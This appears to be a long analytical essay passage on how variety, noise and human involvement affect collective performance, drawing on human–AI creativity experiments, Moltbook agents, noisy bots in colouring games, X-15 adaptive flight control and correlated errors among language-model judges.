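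A mixed network can also look more varied than either of its halves because people's stories differ from the AI's. Suppose the average similarity is 0.16 between two stories by people, 0.16 between two stories by GPT-4o, and 0.08 between a person's story and a GPT-4o story. In a half-and-half pool, about half of all pairs contain one of each, so the average similarity is 0.12. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity, rises from 0.84 to 0.88 although neither group has become more varied.

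There was also only one network of each kind, since 25 positions over 25 rounds account for all 625 stories. Every story in a network descends from earlier ones, so a chance shift towards stories about outer space in the third round could have affected everything that followed.

A larger experiment by the same team, reported in *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), addresses some of these problems. It included 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. AI-only networks again started well but lost diversity, while this time the mixed networks had the highest diversity and high creativity. People in mixed networks also wrote much more varied stories than people in all-human networks, a difference that pooling two vocabularies can't explain. *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, reports that AI agents also kept more of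 their diversity when they interacted with people. Networks that combined GPT and Claude, Anthropic's model, had some of the same benefits without any people.

### Searching for a hidden word

Stories have no right answer, so it's hard to tell whether a varied network is doing well. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used a guessing game with a right answer. Each game had a hidden word, such as "door", "satellite" or "metamorphosis", and lasted ten rounds of ten guesses. After every guess, the player saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. The next player started with only the best guess so far and its score. The hidden word would score about 202, but players didn't know this.

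In some games a different person played each of the ten rounds, and in others one person played them all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played alone in a third set. In the mixed games, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or to Gemini. They ran 200 games of each kind and averaged the best score in each round.

| Players | Average best score | Share of guesses that were different words |
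|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 58% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 37% |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 29% |

The mixed groups scored significantly higher than every other group, and the AI-only groups scored lowest. Gemini made little progress after the fifth round. When the hidden word was "compass", for example, its guesses clustered around musical instruments. A compass is also an instrument, so these guesses presumably scored well enough to seem promising, but more of them didn't lead to the answer.

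Li and colleagues had another language model classify how the players searched. In the AI-only games, Gemini stayed close to the word it had received, whether that word had scored well or badly, in 99% of rounds. People were more likely to try something unrelated when the word they received had scored badly, though the difference was modest, at roughly six percentage points for every 100 points of score.

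*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on how human groups solve problems. The experiments treat a problem as a landscape in which better solutions are higher up. If there is a single peak, a group does best by quickly copying its most successful member, since every step uphill leads towards the top. Copying quickly when there are many peaks leaves everyone on the nearest one, even if others are higher. Groups then benefit from members who think differently, but too much difference makes it hard for them to build on each other's work.

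### Difference, noise and judgement

The mixed groups might have done better because people contributed something, or only because the groups contained two different kinds of player. The games with Gemini and GPT-5.1 help to separate these explanations. Replacing about half of Gemini's rounds with GPT-5.1's raised the average score by 7.6 points, while replacing them with rounds played by people raised it by 22.5. By this comparison, having two kinds of player accounts for about a third of the benefit. It may account for more, because two language models probably differ less from each other than either does from a person.

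The comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding people from the effect of adding stronger players. GPT-5.1 was no better at the game than Gemini, whereas people playing in turns were better than both. A fairer comparison would replace the people with a program that plays as well as they do but in a different way. Skill can't explain the whole result, though, because the mixed groups also outscored the all-human ones.

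Another possibility is that people helped by being erratic. Li and colleagues tested this by changing Gemini's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T before choosing. If one word is nine times as likely as another at T = 1, it is about 23 times as likely at 0.7, the setting in the main experiment, and about seven times as likely at 1.1, the highest setting tested. Higher temperatures made guesses slightly more varied but did not improve scores.

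This fits Ashby's point that variety unrelated to the disturbance is useless to a regulator. Raising the temperature makes unusual guesses a little more common in every round, even when the group is already close to the answer, whereas people varied their guesses more when that was likely to help. The other results also suggest that variety by itself helped little. People who played all ten rounds alone used the highest share of different words (86%) but scored lower than people who took turns. The two AI models together scored better than Gemini alone, though they didn't use a wider range of words.

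The experiment did not test an obvious substitute for people: an AI agent instructed to abandon a low-scoring word and try something unrelated. Li and colleagues gave Gemini the full history of guesses in one test and written advice from the previous player in another. Neither change made a significant difference, but Gemini was still not told when to give up on a word. The useful human habit seems to be a simple rule, so a developer could probably include it in the agent's instructions.

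The headline score also averages all ten rounds, so groups that improve early score higher. All-human groups improved sharply around the seventh and eighth rounds and had caught up with the mixed groups by the last two. People therefore kept the search from getting stuck with or without an AI agent in the group, and Gemini mainly helped groups reach the same level sooner.

### Instructions for a drawing

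*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper decline without people. In vibe coding, someone describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and a model writes the code. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal. In each round, an instructor looked at the target and the best attempt so far, then told GPT-5 how to change the code that drew it. A selector then kept either the new picture or the old one.

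A separate group of people judged the human-led and AI-led drawings to be about equally close to the target after one round. Over 15 rounds, the human-led drawings improved by 23%, while the drawings led by GPT-5 got worse. People wrote instructions averaging 18 words, mostly about what to change next. GPT-5 wrote instructions averaging 755 words that described the target in detail, down to the texture of the fur. Limiting it to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't stop the decline.

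People were better than GPT-5 at noticing what was wrong with the current drawing. Variety among the people does not explain their success, because the drawings turned out almost as good when one person gave all 15 instructions as when a different person gave each one. People's instructions were also more alike from one animal to the next than GPT-5's were.

Unlike in the word game, mixing people and AI did not improve the results here. In the last three rounds, drawings scored about 2.7 when people gave all the instructions, 2.2 when they took three quarters of the turns, 2.0 when they took half and 1.9 when they took a quarter. None of the mixed chains improved from round to round. Dividing the work by role, with people writing the instructions and GPT-5 choosing between the old drawing and the new one, worked much better. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review by Youngblood,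 Mudd and colleagues (2026), reports that this arrangement did no worse than having people do both. The result is surprising because GPT-5's ratings of the finished drawings showed no overall difference between human-led and AI-led ones.

People judged the drawings, so human instructors had the advantage of seeing pictures the way the judges did. This experiment and the word game both used models from 2025, and newer models may not get stuck in the same places.

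### Agents and their owners on Moltbook

These experiments lasted at most 25 rounds, and the people in them had no stake in the result. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, offers a longer test under less controlled conditions. Only AI agents post there, but a person sets up each agent and can change its instructions, sources and model at any time. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 13.5 million posts and comments from the site's first five months and analyses 30,076 agents that posted regularly.

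To measure how varied an agent's posts were in a given week, they turned each post into a vector of length 1, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The product of two such vectors is 1 if the posts are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. If the average of n vectors has length R, then

diversity = 1 − (nR² − 1)/(n − 1)

This is 1 minus the average similarity of two different posts. R² is the average similarity over all n² pairs, including the n pairs in which a post is paired with itself, which the formula removes. If an agent writes the same post every time, R is 1 and the agent's diversity is 0.

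Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users differ by about 0.89 on this scale. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, a Reddit user's posts in a single week scored 0.79 on average and a Moltbook agent's scored 0.49. The agents' diversity fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' diversity didn't fall. The agents also became slightly more alike, though this trend was weaker. Of the agents observed for at least four weeks, 65% showed some decline in diversity, but the decline was statistically clear in only 13%.

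A fall of 0.013 a week comes to about 0.05 in a month, a sixth of the gap between agents and Reddit users. The agents were therefore already narrow when they arrived, and only the later decline counts as collapse. The initial narrowness probably came from how their models were trained and from many agents having a single job, such as commenting on investments. The comparison with Reddit also favours people, since someone who comments on both football and plumbing will look varied without being especially original.

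The agents narrowed even though each had a person behind it, so simply having someone in charge evidently doesn't prevent this. To look for differences between the people, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53. The table compares users whose agents were more varied than the platform's median with users whose agents were less varied. The last two rows include only users who had changed their agent.

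| Survey answer | More varied agents (35 users) | Less varied agents (18 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the agent at least weekly | 69% | 61% |
| Often saw different agents make the same point | 60% | 71% |
| Judged the agent partly by its originality | 69% | 39% |
| Last changed its model settings, tools or sources | 39% | 6% |
| Last changed its memory or stored context | 18% | 47% |

How often people intervened made little difference. Users with varied agents and users with narrow ones both noticed the repetition around them, but they differed in what they wanted from their agents and what they gave them. One user with a highly varied agent had long conversations with it about books and culture, which he or she called giving it "a library card". Another started with an agent that wrote about food prices, noticed that it kept responding to the same things, and widened its subject to finance.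 A third advised feeding an agent "something that is not about AI", because otherwise agents end up writing about agents for other agents. By contrast, a user with a narrow agent said he didn't much care what it wrote as long as it earned approval points and didn't get flagged as spam.

These findings are only associations. Lai and colleagues chose interviewees according to how varied their agents were, then asked them to recall what they had done. They had already told several interviewees that their agent stood out, which may have encouraged talk about originality. All 11 interviewees were men, and most worked in technology. The survey groups are so small that the 6% in the table is a single person. With about 30 questions, one or two differences as large as the one for originality (p = 0.046) could easily appear by chance.

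The agents also ran on different models, and the researchers couldn't tell which agent used which model. A user who switched to a better model would count as having changed the settings, so the new model might explain any improvement. Some users may also have written posts themselves. Even if the association is causal, much of what the successful users did was connect an agent to new material, and a program that added an unfamiliar source every week might have the same effect.

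Agents that write varied posts may also lead other agents to do so. In weeks when a Moltbook community had an unusually large share of these agents, its other agents wrote slightly more varied posts, by about 1.2% over the typical range. But a week with a lot of news could make everyone's posts more varied at once, so this doesn't show that the agents influenced each other.

### People who take their ideas from AI

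People can add outside information to a group only if their contributions are their own. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had some people write short stories unaided and gave others one or five story ideas from a language model. The ideas made individual stories more creative but also more like one another.

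Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique when people worked without AI, but 94% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT overlapped with someone else's. Nine people independently called their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment, each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but ideas across the group were more alike with ChatGPT. A person working alone with ChatGPT would therefore have no reason to suspect a problem.

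Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether the stage at which people turn to AI matters. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some wrote without AI, some saw five suggestions from GPT-4o before they began, and others thought of a metaphor themselves, then saw five suggestions for explaining it. The table shows the average similarity between each metaphor and the mean of the others on the same subject, so lower numbers mean more variety.

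| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Taking ideas from GPT-4o made the metaphors more alike. Using it afterwards had almost no effect on the metaphors, but it did affect the wording. When Dong and Yakura compared metaphors and explanations together, both groups that used AI wrote less varied text than the group that didn't.

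Non-native speakers, who had 34 different first languages, wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers, but this advantage disappeared when GPT-4o supplied the ideas. The evidence that AI reduced the advantage is weak, because a direct test of the reduction was not significant (p = 0.28). Non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language produced the most varied metaphors, but they had chosen to do so and may have differed from the others in other ways.

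Individual writers still have a reason to ask AI for ideas. Other people rated the metaphors in that group as more fitting and better explained. They also rated those by native speakers as more novel and surprising. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors, so a team that depends on a few outstanding ideas would gain little and lose variety.

This loss of variety isn't inevitable, and people may not need to think of the ideas themselves to prevent it. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using 300 plots that a model wrote while playing ten different characters. It reports that people who received these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who had no help. The stories in the original experiment may have been more alike because everyone was drawing on one model in its usual voice. Ghafouri (2025)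 gives the user a larger role in *The Variance Paradox*, predicting that variety will recover only if people treat AI output as raw material instead of accepting it, but offers this as a theory to test.

People can also narrow a shared pool through their preferences. Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of 130,882 chains of pictures on Artbreeder, a website where users modify each other's AI-generated images. Users preferred to work from simpler and less novel pictures, even though more novel pictures led to more popular results, and the chains drifted towards a few themes. AI agents can widen the pool. In another experiment in the review, three AI agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone. The strategy spread among people and survived for four generations of players after the agents had gone.

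### Simulated writers

A developer might try to get the benefits of a group with different backgrounds by simulating its members. Dong and Yakura built a simulated counterpart for each of their writers. They gave a model the writer's age, sex, ethnicity, first language, education, income and political views, among other details, and gave it the same metaphor-writing task. With all three models they tried, the simulated group's metaphors were less varied than those of every human group, including the people who had taken their ideas from GPT-4o. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the variety of people working without AI.

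Having the simulated non-native speakers write in their first languages and then translate helped, raising Claude's figure to about 80%. Higher temperatures helped the other two models to a limited extent. GPT-4o mini improved further at the highest setting, but about one word in seven was then gibberish.

This is good evidence that giving one model a list of personal details doesn't make it write like several hundred different people. It is much weaker evidence for the "cannot" in the paper's title, because Dong and Yakura tested three models on one short task and accept that future systems may narrow the gap. Their result also doesn't contradict the result with ten characters, where the model produced plots and people still wrote the stories.

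The task may have favoured people. Its prompts covered the most boring class the writers had attended, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or programme they had seen and the messiest room they had lived in. The human writers had hundreds of different classes and rooms to remember, while the simulated ones had to invent theirs from much the same starting point. Giving each simulated writer a different real memory would show how much of the gap comes from this. If the gap closed, people would still be needed to supply the memories, but not to write the metaphors.

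## Random inputs in groups and in adaptive controllers

Making Gemini choose its words more randomly didn't help it find hidden words. But random moves can help in other loops, particularly when every sensible move leaves a group stuck. In the clearest experiment on this, people got stuck and machines supplied the random moves.

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online for a colouring puzzle. Each game took place on a network of 20 positions, and each player chose green, orange or purple. The group won once no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could change colour at any time but saw only their neighbours' colours. Their bonus shrank as time passed and vanished after five minutes. Every network had at least six solutions, and some had thousands.

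### How a group gets stuck

Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, stand in a row and have only two colours to choose from. They have chosen green, purple, purple, green, so B and C clash. If B switches to green, B clashes with A instead, and if C switches, C clashes with D. A and D have no clash to fix. If players switch only when this reduces their own clashes, nobody will switch, although purple, green, purple, green would solve the puzzle. This is a local optimum, an arrangement that no single change improves even though a better one exists.

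If B switches to green at random, A clashes with B and switches to purple, which solves the puzzle. If A makes the random move instead, the number of clashes rises from one to two, because B now has the same colour as both neighbours. B may then switch to green, which also solves the puzzle, but A may switch back first and return the group to where it started. So a random move by a middle player always works here, while one by an end player works about half the time.

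### Three noisy bots among seventeen people

In 30 of Shirado and Christakis's games, all 20 players were people. These groups solved 67% of their games, with a median time of 232 seconds, counting each unsolved game as 300 seconds.

In another 180 games, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked one of the three colours at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers placed the bots in the positions with the most neighbours, in those with the fewest, or at random, and didn't tell the people that bots were playing. The table shows the share of games solved and the median time, with 20 games for each combination of randomness and placement.

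| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |
| Random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |

Only the bots with 10% noise and the most neighbours made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015), cutting the median time by more than half. The noisiest bots at the edge of the network had an even shorter median, but their groups failed to solve six of the 20 puzzles, and the overall difference from all-human groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.285). In seven of the nine settings, groups with bots solved a smaller share of puzzles than all-human groups did.

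If the bots had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one p-value this low would turn up by chance about 13% of the time. However, a test covering all the groups together also found a difference (p = 0.024). In the supplementary results, the main finding was stronger after adjusting for the number of solutions each network had (p = 0.005). The well-placed, slightly noisy bots helped most when the network had few solutions.

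The bots also changed how people played with one another. Well-connected bots without noise reduced the number of clashes, but the clashes that no single player could fix lasted longer, because the people around the bots became less likely to try a worse colour. With 10% noise, the well-connected people experimented more and those at the edge experimented less. The clashes that no single player could fix then became shorter, even between people with no link to a bot. With 30% noise, people throughout the network became more erratic. At that level, at least one of the three bots picks at random in 66% of rounds, compared with 27% at 10% noise, so the other players have little time to respond to one random move before the next.

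Even without the bots, people picked a colour that increased their clashes at about 4% of their opportunities, and all-human groups did best when their three best-connected members did this occasionally. Human irregularity can therefore help too, but there was often too little of it where it was needed. People were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were noisier. In 20 further games, where labels showed people which players were bots, the median time was 153 seconds, compared with 103 seconds without them, though this difference was not significant.

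This is good evidence that unpredictability can free a group from a local optimum. It doesn't show that the unpredictability has to come from people, or that the group has to include people. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) reports a similar benefit when machines do all the colouring.

### What a constant input hides

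Varied inputs can also help by revealing how a system works. This matters for adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run, often by estimating the properties of the system they are steering. The heating controller that retunes itself every night is an example. Suppose the difference between the temperatures indoors and outdoors is

y = au + b

where u is the heater's power in kilowatts, a is the warming from each kilowatt, and b is the warming from the flats next door. If the heater always runs at 1 kilowatt and the difference is always 6 degrees, the data show only that a + b = 6. The estimates a = 2 and b = 4 fit perfectly, but so do a = 5 and b = 1. If a frosty night then calls for 3 kilowatts, the first pair predicts a difference of 10 degrees and the second predicts 16.

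Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough, over every window of time, to reveal all the parameters. Write φ for the list of quantities that multiply the unknown parameters, which here is (u, 1). The condition is that some window length T and some positive number α satisfy

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T, for every starting time t

where I is the identity matrix. In words, any error in the estimates, in whatever combination of a and b, must produce a noticeable error in the predictions during every window. One varied day at the start isn't enough, because the condition has to keep holding afterwards.

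If the heater always runs at 1 kilowatt, the integral is T times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Its smaller eigenvalue is zero, so no positive α works. Raising the estimate of a by 1 and lowering that of b by 1 changes the prediction by u − 1, which is zero because u is always 1.

Suppose the heater instead spends half its time at 0 kilowatts and half at 2, switching every hour, and each reading is taken after the temperature settles. The average power is the same, but the integral over a whole number of cycles becomes T times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its smaller eigenvalue is now about 0.38T, so the readings determine both parameters. The input has to vary, but it can be predictable, since a clock can do this switching.

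### Drift and bursting

A simple version of the heating controller shows how noise makes its settings drift when the room is steady. It corrects the heating by k times the room's deviation from its target temperature. After each reading, it raises k by the square of that deviation. This makes sense when the room really is too hot or too cold, because it may need a stronger correction.

But if the room is exactly on target and each thermometer reading is 0.1 degrees too high or too low, the squared error is 0.01 either way, so k rises by 0.01 with every reading. After 1,000 readings it has risen by 10, although nothing about the room has changed. Engineers call this parameter drift.

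Drift can go unnoticed until k is too high for the real system. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein gave the best-known demonstration in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). Their controllers assumed that the system responded with a single slow lag, in which case the loop is stable however strong the feedback. The simulated system also had some faster dynamics. With feedback of strength k, its behaviour depends on the roots of

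s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

For positive k, the loop is stable only while 229 + 458k is less than 31 × 259, so k must stay below about 17. A constant command and a small oscillating disturbance were enough to make the settings drift past that limit.

A command that oscillated at about 16 radians per second also made the loop unstable. The command varied constantly, but the assumed model was badly wrong at that frequency, so the controller adjusted itself wrongly. Variation helps an adaptive controller only if its model is accurate enough at the frequencies involved.

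In *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (1985), Anderson analysed an intermittent version of the problem. The estimates drift during a quiet period until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides varied input, which improves the estimates and calms the loop. Then the drift begins again. An operator would see long stretches of excellent control interrupted by short bursts of violent movement.

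Engineers can prevent this by adding a small test signal at frequencies where the model is accurate. They can also stop the adaptation when there is nothing to learn. In the heating example, ignoring deviations of 0.1 degrees or less would end the drift. Another option is to limit the range of the controller's settings.

An operator's irregular behaviour would be much less dependable. Operators tend to leave a system alone when it is running well, which is when it runs short of information. When they act, they are usually responding to a disturbance, so the effects of the action and the disturbance are hard to separate. If someone turns up the heating whenever the flats next door go cold, the room's temperature may barely change, and the heater will look ineffective in the data.

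### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. It flew both in dense air, where a small movement of the tail had a large effect, and at the edge of space, where the tail had almost no effect. The third aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96 to handle this range of conditions.

The MH-96 raised its gain, the strength of its corrections, until the control system began to oscillate slightly, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. The controller was generating its own test signal, and the size of the oscillation showed how close the system was to instability. It did this without estimating the aircraft's properties.

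The MH-96 controller worked well on most of the 65 flights that used it. Pilots rated the aircraft's handling about the same as that of the other two X-15s in dense air, and better in thin air. The controller also hid changes that pilots were used to feeling, which is an example of Ashby's point that good regulation blocks information. Lowering the landing gear normally tilts an aircraft slightly, so the pilot can feel that the lever has worked, but the MH-96 cancelled the tilt.

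With too little motion, the X-15's gain sometimes drifted too high, and the controls shook briefly when the aircraft next moved. This resembles bursting, although the problem depended partly on slack in the mechanical linkages.

The pilot's commands were useful for steering, but they interfered with the adaptation instead of solving the problem of missing motion. In a ground simulator, a sharp stick movement at high altitude could push the gain so low that the small rockets used for steering there switched off. Engineers added a filter that removed most of the pilot's large, slow movements from the signal that set the gain. The gain still fell at bad moments in flight, and NASA lists "commands by the pilot and other spurious inputs" among the causes.

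### Delay and pilot-induced oscillation

A pilot's corrections can also destabilise an aircraft when they come too late. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's attempts to steady the aircraft keep it swinging or make the swings larger.

Suppose a pilot tries to remove an error by applying a correction of the same size. Without any delay, an error of 1 becomes 0 at the next step. If the pilot responds to the error as it was one step earlier, the rule becomes

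e(t + 1) = e(t) − e(t − 1)

An error that begins as 1, 1 continues as 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and keeps repeating. The error dies away if the corrections are half as strong, but the swings grow if the corrections are any stronger than the error, so a worried pilot who reacts more forcefully makes things worse. Nothing in this loop is random, and the pilot's behaviour is completely predictable.

The *X-15 Pilot Questionnaire* (1961) describes a pilot sustaining an oscillation. As the aircraft slowed from Mach 4 to Mach 3, it became clear that its side-to-side motion was passing through the pilot and back into the controls. The next two or three swings got smaller after he took his hand off the stick, but they grew when he took hold again.

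Slow machinery adds to the delay. The X-15's tail surfaces could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. At half a cycle per second, they could swing smoothly about 8 degrees each way, but they lagged behind any larger command. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, uses an X-15 landing as a case study of this combination.

In at least one part of the flight, the MH-96 was better than a person at preventing oscillations. The aircraft's natural frequency changed rapidly as it fell into denser air, so a pilot correcting the swings by hand could easily mistime an input and make them worse. The MH-96 removed most of the swings before the air became dense enough for this to matter.

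### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was, as of 2014, the only fatal flight accident involving a craft with an adaptive flight controller.

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to an experimental wingtip probe that nobody had tested for flight conditions. A minute after launch, the probe's motor began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. Adams continued the planned experiments, including rocking the wings, and the aircraft began to turn slowly to the right.

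About three minutes after launch, near the top of the climb, Adams switched to direct control of the steering rockets. He was supposed to turn off the MH-96 at the same time, but apparently forgot. He also seems to have misread an instrument with two display modes, responding as if it were in its usual mode. He did not correct the turn, and less than a minute later he reported a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin after three revolutions and entered an upside-down dive. *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, a NASA account, attributes the recovery to some combination of Adams's technique and the aircraft's natural stability. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

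NASA had seen similar trouble on two earlier flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one of them, a fairly modest stick movement set it off. Large, slow signals overloaded the electronics and hid the oscillation that the MH-96 used to adjust its gain. The gain rose when it should have fallen, the surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the resulting delay kept the oscillation going. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch control overloaded them, they could not also control roll.

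The final oscillation was not pilot-induced. Barshi and colleagues conclude that it probably wouldn't have occurred if Adams had turned off the MH-96, and that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when the faults appeared. It is less clear whether Adams was disoriented. In the foreword to *X-15: Extending the Frontiers of Flight* (NASA, 2015), the former X-15 pilot William Dana writes that the faulty instruments may have disoriented him, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

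A. Nobody argued for human caretakers on the assumption that people and machines fail for different reasons. On this flight, the electrical fault affected both. It degraded the automatic control and made the instruments unreliable, and Adams had no backup source of reliable information at that altitude.

### Replacing the controller in simulation

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, then dived and spun, and the controller's gain began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

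They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a mathematical proof of stability. It measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96, accounted for the limits on how far the tail surfaces could move, and kept its adjustments within fixed bounds. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed its flight.

This is reasonable evidence that a better controller could have coped with a severe loss of control on one side. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that modern controllers would have made all of the roughly 200 flights safe. The simulated fault was an assumption about what the arcing did. The simulated pilot was a standard control formula that corrected errors in speed and altitude, so the simulation left out human errors, such as misreading an instrument or forgetting a switch, as well as the spin-recovery techniques that a real pilot knows.

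Both simulations used the same pilot formula, so the improvement came entirely from changing the controller and didn't require a less predictable pilot. A later article by Dydek and colleagues, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), describes a design that also adjusts its gains to the flight conditions.

### When unpredictable input helps

Shirado and Christakis ran another 20 games without any noise from the added players. In these games, three well-connected positions kept fixed colours taken from a known solution. Groups solved 90% of the puzzles, with a median time of 133 seconds. The results did not differ significantly from those with the best noisy bots (p = 0.675), though a moderate difference could go undetected with only 20 games of each kind.

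The fixed players were completely predictable, but their colours carried information about the answer. The researchers had to know the whole network to choose those colours. Noise was useful because it achieved a similar result with bots that needed to see only their neighbours. Fixed colours without information would have done harm, since giving three positions random permanent colours makes such networks unsolvable 62% of the time in simulations.

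Other bots have helped groups by using information instead of noise. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots used local knowledge to influence people's choice of partners in a sharing game, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. In work described by Youngblood and colleagues, bots passed players' guesses to distant parts of a network. This improved the search when the problem was easy to navigate, but the bots lost their advantage when it was harder. Noise, by contrast, helped most in the difficult colouring puzzles.

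The right amount of randomness depends on how quickly the rest of the loop can respond and how much harm a bad move can do. In the colouring game, players can see and fix a new clash within seconds, and the game ends as soon as a random move leads to a solution. An aircraft entering the atmosphere at Mach 5 may have no chance to undo a bad move, so engineers testing it would want a small signal whose effects they could predict.

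Placement matters because a random move has to reach the part of the loop that is stuck. In the colouring experiment, random moves worked best when they came from the best-connected players. In an adaptive controller, the signal has to affect the unknown parameters at frequencies the model describes well. Gächter, an economist who commented on the colouring experiment, suggests using the same approach to find the best level and location of noise in other networks. This is easier with bots than with people, because raising a bot's noise from 10% to 30% only requires changing one number.

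## People supervising automated decisions

A supervisor can protect a loop by catching bad decisions before they take effect, even without adding any variety. This works less well when the supervisor misses the same mistakes as the machine.

### The value of a second checker

Suppose two checkers, human or machine, inspect the same faulty decisions, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

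p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each checker misses 10% of faults, both square roots are 0.3, and the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises that share from 1% to 5.5%. The second checker then catches only 45% of the faults the first missed, instead of 90%.

The checker's accuracy matters about as much as its independence. A second checker that misses 5% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 3.8% undetected, about the same as the 3.7% left by one that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues found this trade-off when they had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly.

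### Mistakes that language models share

Using a second model as the checker is cheap, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. (Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, since two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question count as sharing a mistake.)

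Adding more models doesn't help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a vote among them was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number is

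k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391 on a reading task, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. A hundred such models would be equivalent to about 2.5. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. This calculation can overestimate the benefit of combining models, because it uses only correlations between pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that in open-ended maths and coding, these correlations understate how often all the models fail together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

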